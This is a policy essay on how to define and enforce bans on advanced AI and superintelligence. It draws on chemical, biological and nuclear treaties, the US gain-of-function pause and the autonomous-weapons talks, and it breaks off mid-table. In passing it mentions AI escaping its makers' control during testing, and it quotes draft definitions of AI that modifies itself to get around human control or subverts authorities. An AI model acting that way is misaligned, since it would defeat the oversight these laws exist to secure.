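# Banning AI capabilities and kinds of training without defining them: can such a ban be applied?

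## What a ban on AI has to specify

A prohibition on artificial intelligence (AI) forbids certain AI systems or certain ways of making them, whereas ordinary regulation attaches conditions to them. Earlier prohibitions mostly concern uses of AI. San Francisco and Boston, for example, stopped their authorities from using facial recognition in law enforcement (Schuett, 2019, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*). Since 2025 campaigners and legislators have asked for bans on AI that nobody has built yet, which are harder to write down. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an example treaty (2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed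 a permanent ban in the US Congress (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) roughly means AI far beyond humans in most cognitive work, though each legal text defines it in its own words. Whether a regulator, developer or court could apply a ban on ASI depends on the ban's scope definition, which sets the systems, activities and persons it covers. Schuett divides scope into what a rule covers, whom, where and when, but a prohibition needs a few more parts.

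### The parts of a prohibition

The aim of the rule "No one may build dangerous AI" is clear enough, but a regulator who tried to enforce it could not decide even the first case.

A ban on "dangerous" AI first has to define "dangerous". The word could describe a system that has already hurt somebody, one that could help a competent criminal, or one whose makers cannot predict what it will do. Read loosely, it covers almost every general chatbot, since nearly all of them can help somebody do some harm.

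The banned act is to "build", which does not cover a person who buys, copies, steals or runs a finished system. It is also unclear when building begins, which could be when the chips are ordered, when training starts or when the last adjustment is made before release. The Sanders–Casar bill lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring, but a lawyer's essay, *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, points out that the Act does not forbid developing systems for them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at about human level in all areas.) A company may build such a system internally, and the ban, enforced mainly through fines, applies once the system is in use. That may be tolerable for social scoring, but a ban on deployment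 comes too late if the fear is that a system will escape its makers' control during testing.

Saying that "no one" may build a system doesn't settle who counts as having built it. One company may train the system on chips rented from a second, and a third may adapt the result for its customers. The wording also doesn't mention governments. A treaty binds states first, and they must then bind their own companies and laboratories.

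A ban also has to specify what state of mind makes a violation punishable, because developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. It could punish people who knew, people who ignored a risk they were aware of, or everyone regardless of what they knew. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill are for people who act recklessly. In ordinary legal usage, recklessness means running a risk one is aware of, so a vague description of the risk weakens this part of the ban too.

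A ban has to specify its exceptions. Read literally, the sentence forbids a government laboratory from building a dangerous system to study it. It may also outlaw systems that were lawful before the ban. Scher and colleagues want to keep current, safe applications available, so their draft applies to new training and to research that would advance capabilities.

A ban on AI has to specify what evidence inspectors would use. They can't tell whether a model is dangerous by opening its file, so they need something observable, such as a record of computation, a test result or a company's internal plans. Scher and colleagues would track AI chips, send inspectors to the facilities that house them, interview researchers and listen to whistleblowers. The choice of evidence also affects what the ban covers. Whatever it is called, a ban whose only evidence is chip use will in practice be a ban on certain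 uses of chips.

Last, somebody has to decide what the ban covers. In the draft treaty, an Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members, and a technical body coordinates restrictions and verification. If a text names nobody, a court usually decides after the event. Schuett replies to people who are content with this that vague wording only passes the problem to judges, whose case law then has to meet the same requirements. He concedes that scholars from common-law countries, who are used to courts building definitions, mind this less than civil lawyers like himself.

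### Four ways to leave the object open

Drafters find the thing being banned the hardest of these parts to specify. They can fail to give it a usable definition in four ways, each of which needs a different fix.

A ban may leave its key term undefined, as AI laws often do. Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, collected a hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found that about a third of the jurisdictions had none. In many jurisdictions, judges then use the word's ordinary meaning, but Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, warns that the ordinary meaning of "frontier AI" or "advanced AI" may differ from what specialists mean.

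Other texts define the term only by a feared consequence, for example as AI that could cause human extinction. In the essay, the lawyer argues that nobody can enforce such a ban. The only conclusive proof that a system can destroy humanity is the event the ban is meant to prevent, and until then there are only forecasts, on which experts disagree. A reader objected in the discussion under the essay that most proposals actually limit computing power or chips. The lawyer accepted that the original claim was probably too broad and narrowed it to say that campaigners often have no answer when a lawmaker presses them for specifics. That narrower claim seems right, and campaigners will need a definition once their slogan is turned into a legal clause.

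A definition by purpose covers AI that somebody makes to reach a forbidden end. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons rely on this kind of definition, which stays useful for longer because purposes change less than techniques. But suppose two companies trained identical AI systems, one with a business plan that mentions superintelligence and the other with a plan to sell a programming assistant. Only the first would break the law. The definition also wouldn't cover a company that reached the dangerous ability by accident.

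Finally, a legislature may leave the definition for another body to write later. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill gives a starting figure for computing power, which a secretary would then adjust every year. Without a starting figure, nobody can tell how to obey the ban until that body acts. Delegation is still a respectable drafting practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a statute draw the outer boundary and leave finer classifications to secondary instruments, which officials can revise without reopening the law.

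### Rules, standards and the tests of a good definition

Lawyers describe much of this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule. A driver who goes faster has broken it, whatever the weather or the driver's skill. "Drive carefully" is a standard. To apply it, a judge has to look at the road, the traffic and the light, and decide what driving carefully required.

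Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more later, both for people who must guess what the law requires and for whoever judges them. People are also more likely to comply when they can find out cheaply what the law requires. Kaplow treats a law's complexity as a separate question. A speed limit with different figures for lorries, rain and school hours would still be a rule, because lawmakers set the figures in advance.

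For advanced AI, the cost argument gives reasons both for and against a standard. *From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 chapter on regulating the most advanced systems, notes that only a handful of systems and developers can be at the frontier at any given time. A detailed rule would therefore take a lot of work to write and apply to very few cases, which favors a standard. But what a standard requires is normally settled only after somebody has acted, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. A regulator could avoid this problem by applying a standard in advance, approving or refusing each training run before it starts, but this would give it a great deal of discretion. The chapter also asks how specific requirements should be at each level, from legislation through regulation to voluntary standards, so a statute could use a broad phrase while the regulations under it set a number.

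*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers discussed "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a drastic response from developers or governments. They described a specification problem: the more precisely a red line is defined, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the risk it stands for. They disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description that also fits rules in general.

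Schuett used EU and US law and good legislative practice to derive six requirements that a proposed definition should meet. Maas reports a further proposal, "ex ante clarity", which means that one should be able to tell whether a model falls under the definition, ideally before anybody deploys or even develops it. The table includes this under Schuett's requirement of practicability.

| Test | The drafter's question | Legal root |
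|---|---|---|
| Not too broad | Does it catch systems that need no regulation? | Proportionality |
| Not too narrow | Does it miss systems that the ban exists to stop? | Effectiveness |
| Precise | Does each case fall clearly inside or outside? | Legal certainty in the EU, the vagueness doctrine in the US |
| Understandable | Could people without expert knowledge apply it, at least in principle? | The same |
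| Checkable before the act | Can a developer find out, with the information it has, before it trains or deploys? | Good legislative practice |
| Durable | Will it survive some years of technical progress? | Good legislative practice |

Real definitions often fail these tests. Weitzel found that a quarter of the jurisdictions he surveyed define AI so broadly that a sundial or a dollar-store calculator would qualify. The Outer Space Treaty was too narrow. It bans placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and Maas recounts that the Soviet Union developed a system that could put nuclear weapons in space without strictly putting them in orbit. American export controls of the 1990s were precise but not durable. Their threshold for a "high-performance computer" started at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade.

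The tests also conflict with one another. Carnegie Endowment (2022) describes a trade-off between definitions that compare AI with human intelligence and definitions that name specific technical abilities. Comparisons with humans still apply as technology changes because they don't name specific abilities, but this also makes them vague. Sun and colleagues suggest keeping both kinds of wording, with a conceptual definition that explains what a term means and an operational definition that names the measurement or procedure used to decide a case. This does not remove the specification problem, but when the operational definition no longer fits the technology, a later regulator can use the conceptual one to correct or replace it.

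Schuett advises dropping the word "AI" from scope definitions and combining narrower elements: how developers make a system, what people use it for and what it can do. He doubts that anyone can define general intelligence precisely enough for a legal text, and proposes that legislators instead define abilities that could lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". This definition seems to fail his own first test, since a chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself would fit it. He also thinks legislators can often define capabilities in a yes-or-no way. That is easier to accept for his example, whether a machine can physically manipulate its surroundings, than for hacking, where a system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

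### Models, training and the example model

The distinction between an AI model and an AI system affects what a ban covers. Sun and colleagues define an AI model as a very large set of numbers (the trained parameters) and the specification for computing with them (the architecture). An AI system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. Filters, standing instructions and attached databases are part of the system.

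Who has to comply with a ban depends on whether it covers AI models or the systems built on them. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model because components of the application had drawn the material out. A ban on dangerous systems lets a company keep a model that becomes dangerous as soon as somebody removes a filter. If the ban covers only models, it may miss a person who connects a lawful model to tools that make it dangerous.

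Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training is the first large training run, on general data, which for a language model means text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training is all later training of the same model. It often includes reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for the outcomes of its actions, such as a program that passes its tests. Developers count training computation in FLOPs (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetical step. Post-training can take place months after pre-training, at another company, and can add the very ability that worries a legislator. A ban on "training" a dangerous model should therefore specify whether each later round of training counts as a new act.

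Capability and propensity are also easy to confuse. A capability is what an AI system can do when competently prompted and equipped. Propensity is how often it does something unasked. "Dangerous AI" could refer to a model that can break into a computer network but never tries unless a user tells it to, or to one that often tries unasked but is bad at it.

A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters can be used to compare ways of drafting a ban. Its developer pre-trained it on 15 trillion tokens, then used 5×10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning on coding and security tasks. When testers ask it to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, it completes all the steps in 1 of 10 runs. Because the testers asked for the attack, this result measures the model's capability, not its propensity to attack unasked. Anyone who writes "capable of attacking a network" into a statute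 still has to decide whether one success in ten is enough.

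## What earlier bans show about leaving the object undefined

Governments have banned things before without listing or measuring them. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons cover substances that nobody had invented when the treaties were drafted. The nuclear test ban does not define a nuclear explosion. In 2025 the US government stopped a class of biology experiments more than a year before it published detailed rules for recognizing them. These bans have had very different results, and their wording only partly explains why.

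### The general-purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. The negotiators defined these weapons more broadly than a list of poisons would. Article II, in the text that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes, treats every toxic chemical and its ingredients as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". To be exempt, a chemical must also be of a type and quantity that fit the lawful purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

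An inspector applying the Chemical Weapons Convention to a drum of liquid would first ask whether the contents are toxic, meaning that their chemical action can kill, incapacitate or cause permanent harm. If so, they are a chemical weapon unless the owner has a permitted purpose. The convention permits industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't rely on toxicity (such as poisonous rocket fuel), and law enforcement. The inspector would then check whether the type and amount of chemical fit the stated purpose. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but that work wouldn't explain a stock of several hundred kilograms.

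Chlorine shows why a list of banned chemicals isn't enough on its own. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and factories use it to make PVC, but the German army also released it from cylinders as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. A list would either outlaw water treatment by including chlorine or allow chlorine attacks by leaving it out. Under the criterion, a chlorine cylinder at a waterworks is lawful but becomes a chemical weapon once somebody intends to drop it on a town. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Saraqib in 2018.

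The convention does have lists of chemicals, called schedules, but governments use them to decide what to report and inspectors to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, and no state may keep more than one tonne of them in total. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with wider industrial uses, and plants that make more than set amounts must report this and may be inspected. Each state must also declare any weapons it holds. *Information About the Convention*, a guide from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, gives the deadline as 30 days after the convention takes effect for that state.

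The schedules govern only reporting and inspection, so the ban also covers weapons they don't list. States did not agree to add Novichok nerve agents to the schedules until 2019, but the one used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was already an illegal weapon. Chlorine is on no schedule, so its makers face no routine inspections for it, and investigators usually arrive after an attack.

The permitted purposes can be vague too. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", but the convention lets police use them under an exception for law enforcement, which it doesn't define. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and more than a hundred hostages died. Although the member states had a standing conference that could settle such questions, they took until 2021 to decide that spraying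 drugs of this kind is not a permitted form of law enforcement.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains an earlier version of the criterion. Article I bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. This treaty has no schedules or inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a very large secret weapons program anyway. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military origin only in 1992. The wording plainly covered the anthrax, but other states had no way to check. The lack of an inspectorate very likely explains some of the difference between the two treaties, but perhaps not all of it, because biological work is probably easier to hide than chemical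 production.

### Applying the criterion to AI

AI has begun to matter for the chemical treaty itself. The OPCW asked fifteen experts to study it during 2025, and they published their findings in March 2026 in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Several findings bear on the general-purpose criterion, although neither the executive summary nor the sixteen recommendations mentions it. The experts expect AI tools to help the OPCW anticipate dangerous chemicals that the schedules miss. They also want it to explore using such tools to map the chemicals around known warfare agents, including production routes that need only unlisted ingredients. Other people could use the same tools to design poisons with less time and training. This doesn't seem to require a new definition, since a poison that an AI system helped to design is as much a chemical weapon as any other.

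Recognizing the purpose may get harder. The experts note that automated laboratories, which people can run remotely, could change the usual signs of weapons work. They propose that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, including unusual queries on software that plans chemical synthesis and the acquisition of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". The second sign is close to a working version of the purpose test. The experts add that people may misuse AI by mistake or through ignorance, and the word "intended" in the criterion is of little help in those cases. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention* (Ghionis, 2025) warned the treaty's members of "creeping legitimisation", in which AI applications blur the line between permitted and prohibited work and people gradually get used to it.

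A drafter could try to write the same rule for AI. It might ban all advanced AI systems except those intended for permitted purposes, as long as their type and scale fit those purposes. Suppose the developer of the example model, which sometimes completes a simulated network attack, sells it to companies for writing code and testing their own defenses. Both purposes are permitted, and the ability to attack a network fits because testing defenses requires attacking them. The ban would therefore not cover this model, but it would cover an identical one that another company trained for an extortion gang.

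In chemistry, type and quantity are mainly useful as evidence of purpose. If inspectors find tonnes of sarin in shells, they can infer that it was meant for war without a confession. An AI model rarely provides such evidence. The example model can both write a payroll program and look for security holes in a bank's network. More computation would make it better at both, so a developer could give a peaceful reason for almost any amount. Counting copies doesn't help either, because a company that has one copy of a model can make a thousand at very little cost.

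The word "intended" also leaves out abilities that a developer produces by accident, for instance when training a model to write better software makes it better at breaking into computers. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has a similar but milder gap. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and expressly excludes blinding as a side effect of other lawful military lasers. That exclusion was acceptable because the side effects of lasers are limited. An AI ban with the same exclusion would miss much of what worries its supporters, who fear systems that become dangerous even though their makers meant well.

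One possible repair is to borrow the biological treaty's test of whether the type and quantity of an agent have a peaceful justification. This is more objective than a test of the owner's intent. A regulator could similarly ask whether a programming assistant needs to be able to carry out a 32-step attack. This would cover abilities that a developer produced by accident. But the developer could reply that the ability comes with general programming skill and that security customers want it. The regulator would then have to decide, without guidance from the test, how much attacking skill a programming assistant may have.

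The criterion would still seem to cover deliberate misuse, as its defenders can point out. Under Article I of the chemical treaty, states may not assist anyone "in any way" with a forbidden activity, so a government that tuned a model to design nerve agents for an army would already be in breach. A similar clause for AI could cover a laboratory that trains a model to shut down hospitals, and prosecutors could prove the purpose from its training data, contracts and messages. The clause would need no revision when training methods changed. It could also cover a company that openly sets out to build superintelligence. A UK bill that treats certain research aims as steps towards ASI also relies on purpose. But the criterion is a poor main definition for a ban on capabilities, because it would clear the example model without any assessment of how dangerous it is.

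### The nuclear test ban and "zero yield"

The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, deliberately left their central term undefined. Under Article I, a state may not carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The Clinton administration told the US Senate, in an analysis sent with the treaty, that it had decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

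Very small experiments caused the problems. Weapons laboratories use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium and study how it behaves. In a subcritical experiment, the nuclear chain reaction dies out by itself. In a hydronuclear experiment, it briefly sustains itself and may release no more energy than a few pounds of TNT. Experiments can increase in size from there up to a full explosion, with no natural dividing line. The nuclear powers at first wanted to allow some small explosions but couldn't agree on how small. In 1995 France and the United States announced their support for allowing none, a position that became known as "zero yield".

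Taken literally, a zero-yield limit on nuclear tests is impossible to meet, because even a subcritical experiment splits some atoms and releases a little nuclear energy. The United States reads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as banning any experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction, which is a workable line but isn't in the treaty. In the Senate's 1999 debate, opponents argued that Russia might read the words differently, and the Senate rejected the treaty. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the monitoring network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to around a thousand tonnes of TNT and can't reliably detect one equivalent to a few kilograms inside a steel vessel. The treaty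 allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, and too few of the required states have ratified it.

Even so, the undefined term was clear enough for most of what the ban was meant to stop. Nobody disputes that a ten-kiloton blast is a nuclear explosion, and seismic stations around the world detected all six of the tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The dispute is over experiments with very small yields, which are much less useful for developing a new type of bomb. A numerical threshold in the definition would have settled some of that dispute, but every laboratory would also have known how far it could go.

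Drafters of an AI ban might hope for the same result, in which everyone recognizes the central cases and the borderline cases matter little. They probably would not get it soon, because the example model's success rate of one in ten is in the middle of the range where people disagree. A somewhat better model that succeeds five times in ten could be much more dangerous and still be in dispute.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

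Gain-of-function research gives a virus, bacterium or other organism a new or stronger ability, and some of it makes germs more dangerous. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to stop federal funding for "dangerous" research of this kind. The order defined such research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that could have significant societal consequences and that would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. But it had no operational definition, so laboratories had no set procedure for deciding whether a particular project qualified.

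The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US, asked its grantees to start sorting projects before the guidance they would have to follow existed. On May 7, it asked them to look for projects that might qualify and to identify safe ways of halting them, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025). A second notice on June 18, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) on terminating or suspending such research, gave grantees until June 30 to review all their projects and report any that met the order's definition. NIH would not accept requests for exceptions.

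Universities had to improvise. The University of Michigan (2025) asked researchers who thought their work might qualify to fill in a self-assessment form by June 25 or contact its biosafety staff for help deciding. The form's name referred to the government's 2024 policy on risky biology, which the order was about to replace. In a memo, NIH put biological safety officers in charge of reviewing projects in its own laboratories and asked scientists to identify safe ways of stopping.

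The sharpest dispute arose inside NIH. Its leaders asked staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for every project that could fall under the definition. NIH complained in a public statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff had judged which projects really were dangerous and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, relayed a Washington Post account of what looks like the same episode. According to that account, Memoli overrode the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had considered safe.

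The two accounts are compatible, because the staff applied the definition with their own judgment of what could have serious consequences, while their superiors wanted a list of everything that might fit its wording. Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 in his letter to the White House. NIH had placed twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the outcome about making an agent resistant to treatment. The group objected that most of the suspended studies used common methods to find out how the bacterium becomes resistant, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium.

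The group has an interest in the funding, but it objects to a real weakness in the wording. A scientist who grows drug-resistant bacteria to find the gene responsible has arguably conferred resistance on them. Only the phrase about significant societal consequences could keep such routine work out of the ban, and nobody had yet defined that phrase. In a July 2025 letter, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained that NIH was ignoring a review system that already covered the paused research.

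According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, until early September 2025. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on July 20, 2026. The officials who wrote it describe it as a shift from lists to risk. It keeps the seven outcomes, with some changes, and prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of them and could have significant negative societal consequences. The policy therefore covers research with a substantial risk of causing one of these outcomes unintentionally, whereas the 2025 wording covered unintended outcomes only if they actually happened.

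The new policy also separates dangerous research from "potential" dangerous research, which an agency may fund after a single independent review body has examined it. A project has the potential for a bad outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Results that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The policy gives a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system as an example of serious consequences, but it doesn't define "substantial risk". Reviewers must decide where a non-trivial chance ends and a substantial risk begins. Under a footnote, they must also weigh possible medical benefits.

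In most cases, the lead researcher still makes the first judgment and has to state in writing whether a project qualifies. The institution certifies the answer, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher who fails to recognize and report dangerous work that nobody anticipated can lose federal funding for up to five years. That is a heavy penalty for misjudging an open-ended term, although the researcher can reduce the risk by asking for review first.

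In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the review body because lists cannot cover everything that biology may produce. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports other specialists' fear that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

Putting the policy into effect has taken longer still. Flagged projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the review body and 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage allows departments 180 days for their guidance. A newsletter published on November 17 by the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the policy but mentions no agency guidance. This is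 weak evidence that none existed, but projects that NIH stopped in the summer of 2025 may well have waited over sixteen months for a decision.

Companies that make DNA to order had a similar experience in 2026. They had been screening for sequences that resembled listed ones, but from October 13 a US standard would require them to screen for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. A test of function can cover threats that no list contains, but the people who apply it need more instruction than people who check a list.

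The pause stopped research before anyone had written detailed rules, which could encourage someone who wants to stop AI development quickly. If a mistake could be irreversible, stopping too much research for a year may be better than stopping too little. But NIH already had a file on every project it funded and could halt any of them by withholding money. Those who wrote the policy note that Congress would have to act before they could stop privately funded work. Large AI developers mostly don't depend on federal grants, so an AI ban would need another way to find projects and stop them.

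### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that people define these weapons by what they do. Once a person activates the weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anybody approving the strike. Some weapons that fit this definition contain no AI.

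A group of government experts worked on a more exact version. Their *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 18, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On a plain reading, this covers some guns that navies have carried for decades, which can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Because the description concerns what a weapon can do, it may cover such a gun even if the crew always approves each shot.

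The experts spent a lot of time on single words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a group that follows the talks, records an argument in September 2025 over "lethal". The objection was that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of it, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. The chair kept the word and added that it meant the capacity to kill a person, so a system would still count even when somebody used it only to destroy objects. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that the experts also debated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, named the definition and human control as key disagreements and doubted that the experts would reach consensus.

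In September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus on a text on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts had left open whether the rules would be legally binding, a question that went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November.

The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so any state can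 block one.

The argument over definitions was more than an excuse, because the agreed description only establishes which weapons are under discussion, and states still have to decide which of those to forbid. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the conference's chair expects the next two years to help with this. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. But progress on the wording in September didn't bring the main military powers any closer to a binding ban in November. Campaigners for an AI treaty can expect a good definition to remove one ground for refusing it, but not the others.

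### Conditions under which an open term has worked

Bans that left a term open have worked best when people already agreed on the central cases, the text listed what remained lawful, inspectors could check compliance, and violations were usually discovered. The table omits the autonomous weapons talks because they have not yet produced a ban.

| Ban | Agreement on central cases | Lawful uses named | Independent inspectors | Violations come to light |
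|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, once somebody uses them |
| Biological weapons | Yes | In general terms | No | Seldom |
| Nuclear tests | Yes, except for tiny yields | No | Monitoring stations, but no on-site inspections yet | Yes, except for tiny yields |
| Gain-of-function order of 2025 | No | No | No, the funders and grantees sorted projects | Partly, through grant records |

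The bans differ in too many other ways to show which condition matters most. But the biological treaty shows that agreement on the central cases isn't enough when a state is willing to cheat in secret. The gain-of-function order illustrates the opposite situation, in which the authorities can easily find the projects but disagree with the specialists about which ones count.

For AI, there is little agreement on the central cases. The diplomats who banned chemical weapons knew about the gas attacks at Ypres, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. Most people would agree that a sensible ban would exclude spam filters, but there is no existing system they would all include, and they would probably argue about the example model. They may agree more easily on narrower cases, such as a system that can take down a power grid without help.

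Lawful uses are the easiest condition to supply, because a legislature can list them. Translation and medical imaging could stay legal, and Scher and colleagues want their draft treaty to spare current applications. A list of uses works well for a narrow system that reads X-rays, but it does little to determine whether a general model is legal, since the same model may translate letters and attack networks. The drafter would instead have to list permitted models or levels of ability, which brings back the problem of measurement.

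No international AI inspectorate has powers like the OPCW's. States could create one, as they did for chemical weapons in the 1990s, and Scher and colleagues propose inspections of the facilities that house AI chips. But AI inspectors would have no test for a dangerous model as reliable as the laboratory analysis that OPCW inspectors can use to identify sarin in a sample. They would depend on the developer's records and on trials that may not reveal the model's full ability.

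Some violations would be easy to detect, such as a company selling a forbidden system to the public. Training is easier to conceal, because from outside, a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one running ordinary software, and the finished model is a file that somebody can copy and carry away. If a developer kept the model secret, other people might learn of the violation only from the harm it caused. The largest training runs are harder to hide because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity.

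## How current bills and treaty drafts word the banned system

Nobody has made a superintelligence, so people who want to ban one have to describe it without an existing example. Some drafts compare the system with human beings, others describe the disaster it could cause, and a few do both. When a draft does both, it matters a good deal whether "and" or "or" joins the two parts, because with "or" the ban also covers systems that fit only one of them.

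### The definitions side by side

The best-known wording comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in October 2025. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes its definition of superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that an AI or a cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people together "would certainly count". That clear case doesn't help a regulator decide whether the definition covers a system that beats most experts at most things.

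A more cautious bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would require developers to take part in a federal testing program before releasing their most advanced systems, but would not ban superintelligence. The program would help Congress judge whether such systems could become superintelligent. LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, lists three features to look for: operating alone for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to get around human control. Congress Docket's summary has "superhuman" where LegisLetter's has "match or exceed", which moves the line from human level to somewhere above it.

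The Sanders–Casar bill, as introduced, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It also covers AI that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and both versions were in committee in November 2026, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

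The campaign group ControlAI drafted a UK bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, for sympathetic lawmakers to introduce. It had support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Section 3 of the bill defines the banned system without referring to human intelligence. It describes an AI system that can seriously harm national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police). Lawmakers may have changed the wording since.

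The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, sets a much higher threshold. Its draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI with cognitive performance so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. He worries most about systems that are high in all three.

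| Text | The system it describes | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
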